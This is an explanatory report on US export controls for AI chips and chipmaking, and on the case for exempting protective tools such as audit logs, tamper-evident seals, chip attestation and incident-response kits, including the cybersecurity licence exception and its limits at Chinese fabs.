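# Exempting security tools from export controls on AI chips and chipmaking

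## What AI chip export controls restrict, and what a security exemption changes

An export control is a law that requires government permission, usually a licence, before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad or reach certain users. The United States applies such controls to the chips that train and run large AI models and to the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The present chip controls date from October 2022. According to a BIS press release, they aim to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced computing chips.

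The exporting government might be better off if a few of the items under or near these controls reached their destination. For example, a seal that reveals whether someone has opened a crate of chips helps an inspector find out where the chips went, without making them faster or more plentiful. A security exemption would let such items through. "Exemption" here means any rule that frees an item or a transfer from a restriction that would otherwise apply. Lawmakers have already written exemptions for protective items into the law on cybersecurity, encryption and nuclear equipment, but for AI chips the idea is mostly still a proposal. Its effect would depend on what the controls cover, which includes much more than chips.

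### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, which engineers at a firm such as Nvidia create with specialised software. The main US provision on this stage and the next is § 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It requires exporters to get a licence for design software if they know that someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). China is the most important of the embargoed countries for chips, and "China" below means the whole group and Macau unless the difference matters.

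The design then goes to a chip factory, or fab, where machines print and etch the circuits onto silicon wafers. This stage has the most controls. Many of the machines are on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled items, so exporting them to China requires a licence. Section 744.23 also requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips. If the exporter cannot tell how advanced the facility is, the requirement covers only equipment, materials, software and technology in the list's electronics category. Another paragraph of the section covers listed items that would help a Chinese firm build its own chipmaking machines.

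An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this memory under export controls in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Export controls are light on the packaging work but strict on the finished chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told fabs and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest chip control. A BIS notice (2026) lists the ways to rebut that presumption, such as showing that BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS narrowed these options in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel, for example, can no longer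 count as "authorized" and need BIS approval by name.

An assembler next mounts the chips in servers, which need licences much as bare chips do. Most of this work happens outside the United States, especially in Taiwan. US law applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects certain foreign-made goods to the EAR because they were made with US technology.

The controls used to largely end once chips were delivered to a data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing capacity in Malaysia on chips it could not buy for use in Shanghai. The November 2026 rule deals with this gap.

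### Item, use and recipient

Each of these controls is triggered by the item, its use or its recipient. Under item-based controls, a chip above a set performance needs a licence for certain destinations, whoever orders it. End-use controls, such as the advanced-fab provision in § 744.23, can apply even to an ordinary pump. The best-known recipient-based control is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, often for every item under the EAR. A company's home country can have a similar effect. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

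A single shipment can set off all three triggers, and lifting one leaves the others in place. A protective tool may therefore need a licence even if it is harmless and on no control list. For example, software that records every wafer's path through an advanced Chinese fab is arguably in use in "production", and if so it needs a licence.

### The legal forms of an exemption

A drafter who wants to let something through can do it in three ways.

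An exclusion is part of the definition of what the law controls, so the control never applies to what it excludes. In § 744.23, for instance, BIS defines chip "production" to exclude assembly, testing and packaging that do not alter the chip's technology level.

A licence exception keeps an item under control but lets exporters send it abroad without an individual licence if they meet stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Interactive EAR* lists Authorized Cybersecurity Exports among these exceptions.

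Under a presumption of approval, the exporter must still apply, and the authority approves the application unless it has a reason to refuse. Under § 744.23, BIS applies this presumption to applications for end users headquartered in the United States or listed partner countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in them.

The three differ greatly in how much the government learns about an export. Under an exclusion, the exporter decides that the item fits the definition and ships it, and BIS may never hear of it. An exporter who uses a licence exception certifies that the conditions are met and must keep records, and BIS can suspend or revoke the exception without notice, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* sets out. Under a presumption of approval, officials review the deal before anything ships. The applicant has to wait for that review, which is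 a serious drawback when the export is a fix for a break-in that is still going on.

### Five protective tools

A protective tool is a good, program, service or piece of know-how whose main function is to secure, count, inspect or verify. Its opposite is a capability-enhancing tool, which lets its user make more or better chips or get more computing from them. This report uses five recurring examples, and not all of them are clearly protective.

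- An audit log for a fab is software that records which wafers entered, which machines handled them and how many chips came out, in a form that nobody can quietly edit afterwards. An auditor could compare its totals with the factory's declared output.
- A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a container, a server or a rack. It is worth little alone. It needs a custody record, a log of who held each wafer or chip at each step, so that a broken seal points to a time and a holder.
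- Chip attestation software makes a processor issue a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and of the software it is running. Someone far away can then check that a chip is the one on the invoice and that nobody has altered its code.
- A wafer inspection machine scans wafers for defects during manufacture. In an inspector's hands it could help establish what a factory is really making. In a production engineer's hands it locates the faults that lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and so it helps the factory make more good chips. It is the hardest of the five to place.
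- An incident-response kit is the collection of programs, samples of malicious code and written instructions that specialists use to find out how an intruder got into a network and to get them out. Some of its contents would serve an intruder too.

The triggers apply differently to these items. The inspection machine may itself be on the list. The seal is unlikely to be, and whether it needs a licence will depend on who receives it and where they put it. The controls on AI chips also cover associated software and technology, and attestation software that works only with one controlled processor might count as either. The kit may go to a victim that is on the Entity List.

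### US law in December 2026

Exporters need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications for these licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review. The most advanced chip BIS has allowed on this basis is Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips.

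License applications to supply an advanced Chinese-owned fab still generally face a presumption of denial under the February 2025 version of § 744.23, parts of which BIS has since amended. That version also provides for case-by-case review where a foreign product outside the controls does the same job. This might help exporters of seals or logging programs, since neither is an American speciality.

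Before November 2026, US exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including China, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion, which is the movement of an exported item to an unauthorised user or place. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, though the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

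The larger change in the November rule is a new control on data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, and for associated software and technology, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. TechCrunch put that at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts sites together if a network link lets them work as one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

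National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre whose chips arrived lawfully must still get authorisation if it later starts selling that much computing to Chinese firms. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Exporters must gather evidence of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply that evidence, Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming guilty knowledge on the exporter's part, while National Law Review describes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Exporters therefore have a legal reason to want reliable information from inside data centres they do not run, and some protective tools are designed to produce it. Attestation, for example, could show which chips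 are running where, but not who ultimately owns the customer.

The rule does contain one exemption by function. Computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products in an online shop, needs no licence if an online report goes to BIS. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest. So BIS is willing to exempt a purpose rather than a product. But it exempted recommender systems because they pose less of a threat. The case for a security tool must go further and show that the tool's arrival leaves the exporting country safer.

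The rule is not quite settled. It is an interim final rule, which means it is already in force while BIS takes comments, until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale also questions whether existing statute lets BIS regulate remote computing as such, and notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it that authority. The House has passed the bill, but it is not law.

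Congress may go further within weeks. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that three chip bills had cleared the last objection to their inclusion in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a tracking mechanism for exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment from allied countries. The third bill is the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced, it would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, giving Congress time to block a licence by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. The version Eastland describes would also stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and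 other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

The final text of the defence act was not yet public when Eastland reported that it could be released within the week. Congress has passed such an act every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law. At the time of the report, however, they had not yet become law, and it was not known what exemption, if any, their final wording would include.

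No general exemption for security tools currently appears in § 744.23, in the restrictions on licence exceptions for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, or in the November rule's summary of its own provisions, though a narrower clause elsewhere in the EAR may well help a particular tool. As of December 2025, part 740 of the EAR allowed only a handful of licence exceptions for advanced chips going to China. These covered such things as replacement parts, government use and high-bandwidth memory, and did not include the exceptions for encryption and for cybersecurity exports. The same provision also listed an exception for the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that define a model), which BIS removed in November 2026, and one for chip manufacturing, which it kept. For the most tightly controlled chipmaking equipment, only the government exception was available. A security program with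 its own classification might still be exported under the encryption or cybersecurity exception, if no end-use control prohibits it.

Section 744.23 provides that no licence exception can override its control on advanced Chinese fabs. If BIS added an exception for audit logs or seals to part 740, alongside the existing exceptions, it would have no effect at those fabs, which outside auditors would most like to see, unless BIS also rewrote § 744.23.

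## Why a government would let protective tools through

BIS would need a good reason to amend § 744.23 to exempt seals and logging software. Officials, security firms and think tanks have offered several reasons to exempt protective tools, mostly in debates about cybersecurity software and AI chips rather than chip factories. Most of these reasons apply only to some tools and destinations.

### Theft and diversion abroad

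An exported AI chip can harm the exporting country even if the buyer is honest. If the data centre has poor security, thieves may steal the chip, or break into the network and copy the AI models running there, and pass what they took to the people the controls target. Better locks and security software make this less likely, so the exporting country benefits from supplying them.

BIS used similar reasoning in 2024, when it began letting approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*, BIS expected the change to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at those sites and to reduce paperwork. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the conditions could include new security measures and inspections by US officials. BIS made security a condition of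 receiving chips but did not exempt the security equipment itself. Still, a government that requires monitoring at a foreign site has little reason to delay the monitoring equipment.

How much the equipment would help depends on who the thief is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Guards and firewalls protect a customer from outsiders, so they would not have stopped this smuggler, who was the customer. Attestation software that reported to someone abroad might have helped, because the reports would have stopped when the smuggler unplugged the chips.

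The main objection is that security tools also protect a rival's secret work. Network monitoring at a Chinese military laboratory keeps out American intelligence services as well as thieves. This leaves the exporting country worse off, even though the laboratory is using the tool as its maker intended. An audit log, by contrast, lets outsiders see what they could not see before.

The case for an exemption also depends on where the tool is going. Tao Burga, in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues for lighter controls on chips with built-in security features, but only for allied and neutral countries, because a hostile state might defeat the features. The theft argument is therefore fairly strong for a data centre in Poland, but it is weak for one in Shanghai unless the tool opens the site to inspection.

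### Rules that depend on inspection

A government that sets conditions abroad needs a way to check that they are met. If the checking tool needs a licence and the licence is slow to come, the government can't use the tool to check compliance in the meantime. According to CNAS, the current controls restrict buyers broadly because officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. On that view, better checking tools would let the government restrict fewer buyers.

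The November 2026 rule on data centres, which limits computing for Chinese-headquartered customers, could create this kind of circular problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to work out whether BIS could count their sites together, and whether to separate those customers' computing from everyone else's. Someone therefore has to track how much computing those customers use, and attestation software could supply part of the evidence. But the rule also covers software associated with the chips, so an exporter who already knew that a site was over the limit might need a licence to send the attestation software that would measure the excess.

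In practice the problem is smaller than it sounds. The customer records that BIS wants are documents, which a data centre can simply send. Officials who impose a condition can also approve the tool for checking it in the same licence. For example, BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 states that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China now need licences for chipmaking equipment, and that BIS controls their capacity and technology level. A licence that caps a fab's capacity could also authorise the software that counts its wafers. A separate exemption is useful when the auditor is not a party to that licence, or when another law or a treaty requires the audit. The argument for an exemption therefore matters more for proposed rules than for those in force.

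### Intrusions and the licensing timetable

An intruder in a chip designer's network can keep copying files while defenders wait for a licence to send their security tools, and may have copied everything worth protecting before the licence is granted.

The legal timetable alone gives this argument some support. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, describes the steps. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to one committee and then, if necessary, a second. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though the count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for an answer from the applicant.

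Real waits are often longer. BIS took 38 days on average in fiscal year 2023, and by its own count 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. Almost all of the rise from 38 to 62 had happened by the end of 2024, before Jeffrey Kessler took over BIS in March 2025, although a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July blames the bureau's current leadership for it. The 2025 average covers only the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed that year, so applications still in the queue don't raise it, however old they are.

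Semiconductor firms report much longer waits. The average wait for chip exports to allies was 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data from the firms' trade association in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026, and 56% of those who answered the question reported an average wait of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days among the 20 firms that named China as a main market and 135 among seven others. Trade associations distributed the survey, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to reply. Members of the US-China Business Council, which lobbies for trade with China, reported in its *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) that some applications had been pending for one to two years, whereas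 most firms remembered comparable licences taking one to three months in the past.

The causes of delay have little to do with protective tools. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reports that BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 during a policy review. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees told NPR that fear of a wrong decision had since led Kessler to screen every application himself. The Commerce Department defends slower review as deliberate. In Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), a spokesperson promised that BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave security questions. A tamper-evident seal raises no such questions, but if it needs a licence,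 it waits in the same queue as a lithography machine, and an exemption would remove it from that queue.

Faster licensing might be enough without an exemption. During a government shutdown, BIS gave priority to applications urgently needed to protect US national security or the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security safety*. BIS could offer incident responders something similar all year round. But the examples it gave were military operations, and a break-in at a foreign chip company might not qualify. If the victim is on the Entity List, BIS would probably just refuse the application sooner. It granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual cases such as winding down a business in a sanctioned country.

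Speed is a good reason to exempt urgent tools, such as incident-response kits and fixes for security holes, but not seals or inspection machines. A seal can usually be ready when the crate is, and factories plan purchases of inspection machines long in advance.

### Tools that both sides can examine

An audit log is useful only if both the factory and the auditor trust the device that records it. The factory may suspect that the device is spying on its production secrets, and the auditor may suspect that the factory has altered it. Each could check by taking a copy apart. For the factory to check, the exporter has to hand over source code or design documents, and under a control such as § 744.23 those may need a licence just as the device does. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their equipment.

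The US National Security Agency presented the Clipper chip as a security device, but it contained a back door through which officials could read private data. CNAS cites this case and concludes that security features in AI chips should contain no secret access. Foreign buyers who remember Clipper will want to check for themselves that there is none.

But people who study a device to decide whether to trust it also learn how to cheat it. How serious this is depends on the tool. Good cryptographic software stays secure even when everyone can read the code, as long as the keys remain secret. However, someone who has taken apart a hundred seals may well learn to forge one.

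Publishing software can remove the need for an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) notes that the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to software that meets their conditions for being "published". A developer who published the code of an audit log could let both sides read it without a new exemption, though unpublished manuals and the hardware might still need licences.

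### Defenders who have done nothing wrong

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's software but is not sure whether the program that demonstrates it is subject to export controls. Applying for a licence takes time, and a wrong guess may lead to a penalty, so the researcher keeps quiet and the flaw goes unfixed. Because criminals do not apply for licences, the requirement delays only the people trying to stop them.

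BIS accepted this argument in the 2021 rule, which created a licence exception for cybersecurity exports "to avoid impeding legitimate cybersecurity research and incident response activities". Almost 300 public comments on a 2015 draft had raised such concerns.

BIS estimated that each application would take 29.6 minutes, or about $15 at $30 an hour, and expected the 2021 rule to produce 170 more applications a year. That estimate covers little more than filling in the form. In the CSIS survey, 40% of firms had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help them get licences, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid certain categories of controlled item. Nearly all of these firms had full-time compliance staff, which an independent researcher does not have. Nobody knows how many researchers have kept quiet, because people rarely leave a record of deciding not to share something.

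When the government grants an exemption, it loses information. BIS learns from a licence application who is buying, and several applications together may reveal a network that is buying through front companies. Exporters who use the 2021 exception send BIS no paperwork. The rule also leaves some technology outside its controls altogether. BIS kept the right to check that exporters of that technology are complying, but it has to know which exporters to ask.

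The value of this information is hard to judge. BIS seldom visits the buyer before it decides. Only 54 of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 took place before shipment. Requiring a report of each export, as the November 2026 rule does for chips for US-headquartered recipients, would keep much of the information without the wait, but it would not stop a bad shipment.

### A break-even model

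These considerations pull in different directions, and a simple model shows how they trade off. It uses five quantities:

- q is the share of transfers that the recipient misuses.
- L is the benefit lost to delay on each honest transfer.
- k is the cost of one application.
- r is the share of misuse that licensing stops.
- c is the harm of one misuse.

Under an exemption, the average cost per transfer is simply the expected harm, q × c. Under licensing, every applicant pays k, the honest ones lose L, and some misuse gets through anyway, so the average cost is k + (1 − q) × L + q × (1 − r) × c. Setting the exemption's cost below the licence's and solving for q gives the condition under which exemption is better:

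q < (L + k) / (L + r × c)

If L = 20, k = 1 and c = 500, in any unit of value, and r = 0.8, the limit is 21 / 420, or 5%. These numbers are invented. At that limit, five of every 100 transfers are misuse, and an exemption and licensing each lose 2,500. The exemption loses 5 × 500 to misuse. Licensing loses 100 to applications, 95 × 20 = 1,900 to delay and 500 to the one misuse it fails to stop.

The result depends heavily on c. With the other numbers unchanged:

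| Harm of one misuse (c) | Exemption is better if misuse is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 35% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.05% |

A single exemption for "security tools" would treat seals and inspection machines alike, although the harm from misusing them is very different. A misused seal does almost no harm, so exempting seals would be worthwhile even if many buyers were dishonest. An inspection machine that raises the yield of an advanced fab could do a great deal of harm if misused, and even one dishonest buyer in a hundred might be too many.

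Longer delays strengthen the case for exemption. If L grew in proportion to the average wait, the rise from 38 to 62 days would increase L from 20 to about 33 and the limit from 5% to nearly 8%. L grows faster with delay during a break-in, because most of the benefit may be gone within days.

Only two of these quantities have been estimated, and only in part. BIS has estimated the paperwork in k. Surveys roughly estimate the sales that firms lose to delay, but L should measure what the exporting country loses in security, which nobody appears to have measured. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require the government to report average and median licence times by country and type of item, which would at least show how long the delays are.

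There seem to be no measurements of q, r or c. Refusal rates are a poor substitute. Malay Mail reported that BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, but some of the denied applicants may have been honest and some of the approved ones dishonest.

The model also leaves out two of the objections above. If each application gives the government information worth i, the numerator becomes L + k − i. With i = 5, the limit falls from 5% to 3.8%. If a tool shields a rival's secret work, even its honest use harms the exporting country, so L may be negative, which would make delay a benefit.

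Removing the licence requirement will also change q. Buyers who would never have risked an application may start placing orders, and sellers may relabel other products to fit the exemption. The relevant misuse rate is the one after the exemption takes effect, and it could be well above anything BIS sees in its licence files.

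## The exemption for vulnerability reports and incident response

US export law already has an exemption for people who report security flaws and respond to break-ins. It corrects an earlier international control that was aimed at spies but also covered these people, and the correction took from 2013 to 2022. The exemption works well when a chip factory in Taiwan is hacked, but at an advanced factory in China, other export rules override most of it.

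### How the control caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting states that agrees on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own law. In 2013 it added tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly a program that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change what the computer does. The new entries covered the equipment and software that deliver and steer such programs, and the know-how for developing them. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* explains that they did not cover the intrusion software itself. An exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, needs no licence under these entries, but the launcher that delivers it may.

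BIS wanted the control because such tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or sabotage. But companies also hire penetration testers to find holes in their networks by attacking them, and the testers need the same tools. A good vulnerability report often explains how to exploit the flaw so that the software's maker can reproduce it, and that explanation can count as know-how for developing intrusion software.

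The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a US version of the control in May 2015. According to its later account, it received nearly 300 comments, and many commenters said the entries were technically inaccurate and covered more than BIS intended. Commenters also objected to the licensing burden on transactions that improve security, and warned that the control on know-how "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The United States went back to Wassenaar and negotiated changes in 2016 and 2017. Narrowing only the US draft would have left the Wassenaar text unchanged for every other member.

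Wassenaar published the new text in December 2017. The entries for equipment and software now used the phrase "command and control", which describes attackers' tools more precisely. One note exempted any technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and another exempted software that only delivers updates.

BIS took almost four more years to write this into US law. Its interim rule of October 2021 took effect in March 2022, and the final rule followed on 26 May 2022. BIS received only 12 comments on the interim rule, which suggests that the 2017 changes had addressed most of the objections, though the short comment period of 45 days may also have kept the number low.

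### What counts as disclosure and response

"Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organisations that have the same responsibility, in order to address the incident.

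Both definitions therefore depend on who receives the information and why. BIS's examples of suitable recipients include a company's network administrators, its security operations centre, the organisers of bug bounty schemes (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) and the engineers who develop the affected product. A hacked factory's security staff would qualify, but not its sales department.

Some commenters argued that the definitions were too narrow, because researchers share information about weaknesses before any attack and cannot always show that each piece was "necessary". BIS kept the wording and replied in the Federal Register (2022) that the control had never covered much of the information they were worried about, such as descriptions of attackers' methods or warnings about a vulnerable product.

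BIS's guidance allows some preparation. Exercises in which one team attacks a network and another defends it can qualify if their purpose is to find and fix holes. But a seller cannot justify sending launchers to private Chinese customers in general by saying the tools will improve their security. As a result, a factory in China may get help more easily after a break-in than before one.

Updates have a separate exclusion because an automatic updater, like a launcher, puts new code on a remote machine and changes how the machine behaves. The note exempts software that is specially designed for updates and limited to them, on two conditions. The updater must operate only with permission from the owner or administrator of the receiving system, and the updated program must not itself be intrusion software or a controlled launcher. A security fix for a chip factory's servers would normally meet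 both conditions.

The exemption takes two legal forms. Know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response is *excluded* from the relevant entries, whoever receives it. Launchers and similar tools have only a *licence exception*, which is limited to certain countries and recipients. A US firm could therefore explain the technical details of an attack to a Chinese government agency without a licence under the cyber entries, but would need one to send the launcher that reproduces it.

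### License Exception ACE, step by step

The licence exception is called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The eCFR publishes its current text online as § 740.22 of the EAR.

An exporter first checks what the item is, because many security products do not need ACE. Published software is not subject to the EAR. The cyber entries do not cover exploits or ordinary firewalls and intrusion detectors. A tool with working encryption generally falls under the encryption entries, which have their own exception. ACE matters mainly for launchers and command-and-control tools without such encryption, for know-how shared for purposes other than vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and for systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country.

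The next things to check are the country and the recipient. The EAR sort countries into groups, and a country can be in several. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Group D has five parts: D:1 for national security concerns, D:2 to D:4 for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and D:5 for arms embargoes. China is in both D:1 and D:5. According to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022), nearly 40 countries have special conditions under ACE.

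| Country group | Government recipient | Private recipient |
|---|---|---|
| E:1 or E:2 | ACE unavailable | ACE unavailable |
| D:1 or D:5, including China | Generally unavailable | Available for disclosure or response, or to a favoured recipient |
| Only D:2, D:3 or D:4, including Taiwan | Generally unavailable | Available |
| None of these | Available | Available |

The favoured recipients are subsidiaries of US companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions. In China they can receive launchers and the related know-how without having had a break-in, but not the traffic-search systems. The definition of a government recipient excludes favoured recipients, so even a state-owned Chinese bank appears to qualify. A Chinese-owned chip factory does not qualify, but the Shanghai office of an American chip designer might, as a US subsidiary.

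The table uses the word "generally" because there are exceptions for a few countries in both Group D and Group A:6, a group of US partners. The 2021 rule named Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national computer emergency teams can receive cybersecurity items to respond to an incident, handle a vulnerability or investigate a crime. Their police and courts can receive only "digital artifacts", the traces and programs found on a hacked system, and only if the system belonged to a favoured recipient.

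Finally, ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's permission. A penetration test passes this step because the system's owner has ordered it. ACE would not cover a kit that a hacked company plans to use to break into the intruder's own server, whatever the company's reasons.

ACE also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States shares controlled know-how with a foreign national. A US response firm can therefore share such know-how with a privately employed Chinese engineer on its team without a licence, but not with an Iranian national.

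### Why the exception stops at governments

BIS refuses ACE to Group D governments even during an incident, although a hacked ministry needs help as much as a hacked company and may face the same intruder. It fears that people acting for these governments would get cybersecurity items "for activities contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". A launcher that tests whether a ministry has fixed a vulnerability can also exploit it in someone else's network. Private companies might misuse the launcher too, but a government with its own intelligence services has more reason to do so and more people with the skills.

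The bar covers anyone who acts on a government's behalf. One company told BIS that this would discourage work with foreign bug hunters, since exporters would have to check their government ties before talking to them. BIS accepted that some checks would be necessary but kept the bar, arguing in the Federal Register that the requirement was narrow enough not to hold up legitimate work.

In an example from BIS's guidance, a US company plans to train the security staff of a private partner in a D:1 country, which ACE permits. The partner then invites a few local government officials, who may bring consultants. The company now needs a licence if controlled items will be released to them, even though the subject and main audience haven't changed.

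When a chip factory in China responds to a security incident, a US firm may use ACE to help the factory's own security team. If Chinese police or the national emergency team takes over the response, the cyber entries still let the firm share excluded know-how with them, but not launchers.

### A hacked factory in Taiwan

Suppose an intruder has been copying files from a chip factory for weeks. A US security firm offers a written analysis of the malicious code, samples of the code, a program that searches computers for traces of the intruder, and a launcher that repeats the attack to test the repair.

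Only the launcher is likely to need ACE. The samples are intrusion software, and the search program is a detection product. The analysis may contain know-how for developing intrusion software, but the incident response exclusion covers it. If the launcher has working encryption, the encryption exception applies instead of ACE. Everything in the package that hasn't already been published remains subject to the EAR, which will matter in China.

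The 2021 rule placed Taiwan in D:3 and A:6, but not in D:1 or D:5. A private factory there can receive the launcher under ACE whether or not it has had a break-in, as long as the US firm has no reason to expect unauthorised use. Section 744.23's control on advanced fabs does not apply, because it covers factories in Macau and the D:5 countries. The firm still has to check the Entity List, but it can ship the package the same day if the factory is not on it.

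Sharing evidence with the authorities is a little harder. If the firm finds the intruder's own launcher on the factory's servers, ACE lets it send the launcher to Taiwan's national emergency team. ACE lets it send the launcher straight to the police only if the factory is a favoured recipient, for example because it is a US subsidiary. BIS narrowed this clause in 2022 after finding that its first draft let exporters send such traces to anyone in these countries, and any cybersecurity item to their police.

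### A private factory in China

If the factory is in China, ACE still allows the launcher to be exported, but only for the response and only to the people responsible for it. However, ACE removes only the licence requirement that applies because the launcher is on the cyber part of the control list. Three other rules may still apply.

The Entity List comes first because it is the easiest to check. If the factory is on it, the US firm may need a licence for the whole package, including the malware samples and the written analysis.

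In September 2025, BIS published an Affiliates Rule that would also extend these requirements to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties. Listed parties' shares are added together, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so a factory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, the restrictions apply only to the listed companies and addresses themselves. Helping an unlisted subsidiary may therefore require a licence once the suspension ends.

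Section 744.23 is a larger obstacle if the factory makes advanced chips, because ACE cannot override the section's licence requirement for items used to develop or produce chips there. The exclusion for know-how does not help either. It takes the written analysis off the cyber part of the control list, but the analysis then becomes "EAR99", BIS's label for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list. BIS confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) that § 744.23 covers EAR99 technology for work such as maintaining machines, if the technology is for use in production at an advanced fab.

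Much then depends on whether cleaning a network counts as use in production. Using a program to remove an intruder from the accounts department's network probably doesn't count, but using one to remove malicious code from the computers that run the etching machines arguably does, because the production line may not run until the code is gone. The design network, which an intruder would most want to steal from, falls between these cases. If the factory develops new chips there, the response could count as use in development.

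Whether the control applies also depends on the boundary of the facility. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) treats each building as a separate facility, so an older production line on the same campus as an advanced one can fall outside the control if it has its own building. If the two lines share a building, the control covers both. BIS later added that "facility" includes places for late-stage product engineering, not just the production floor. Computer networks cross these boundaries, so a single login server may serve the accounts department, the engineers and two production buildings, and a responder can hardly clean only the part that one of them uses.

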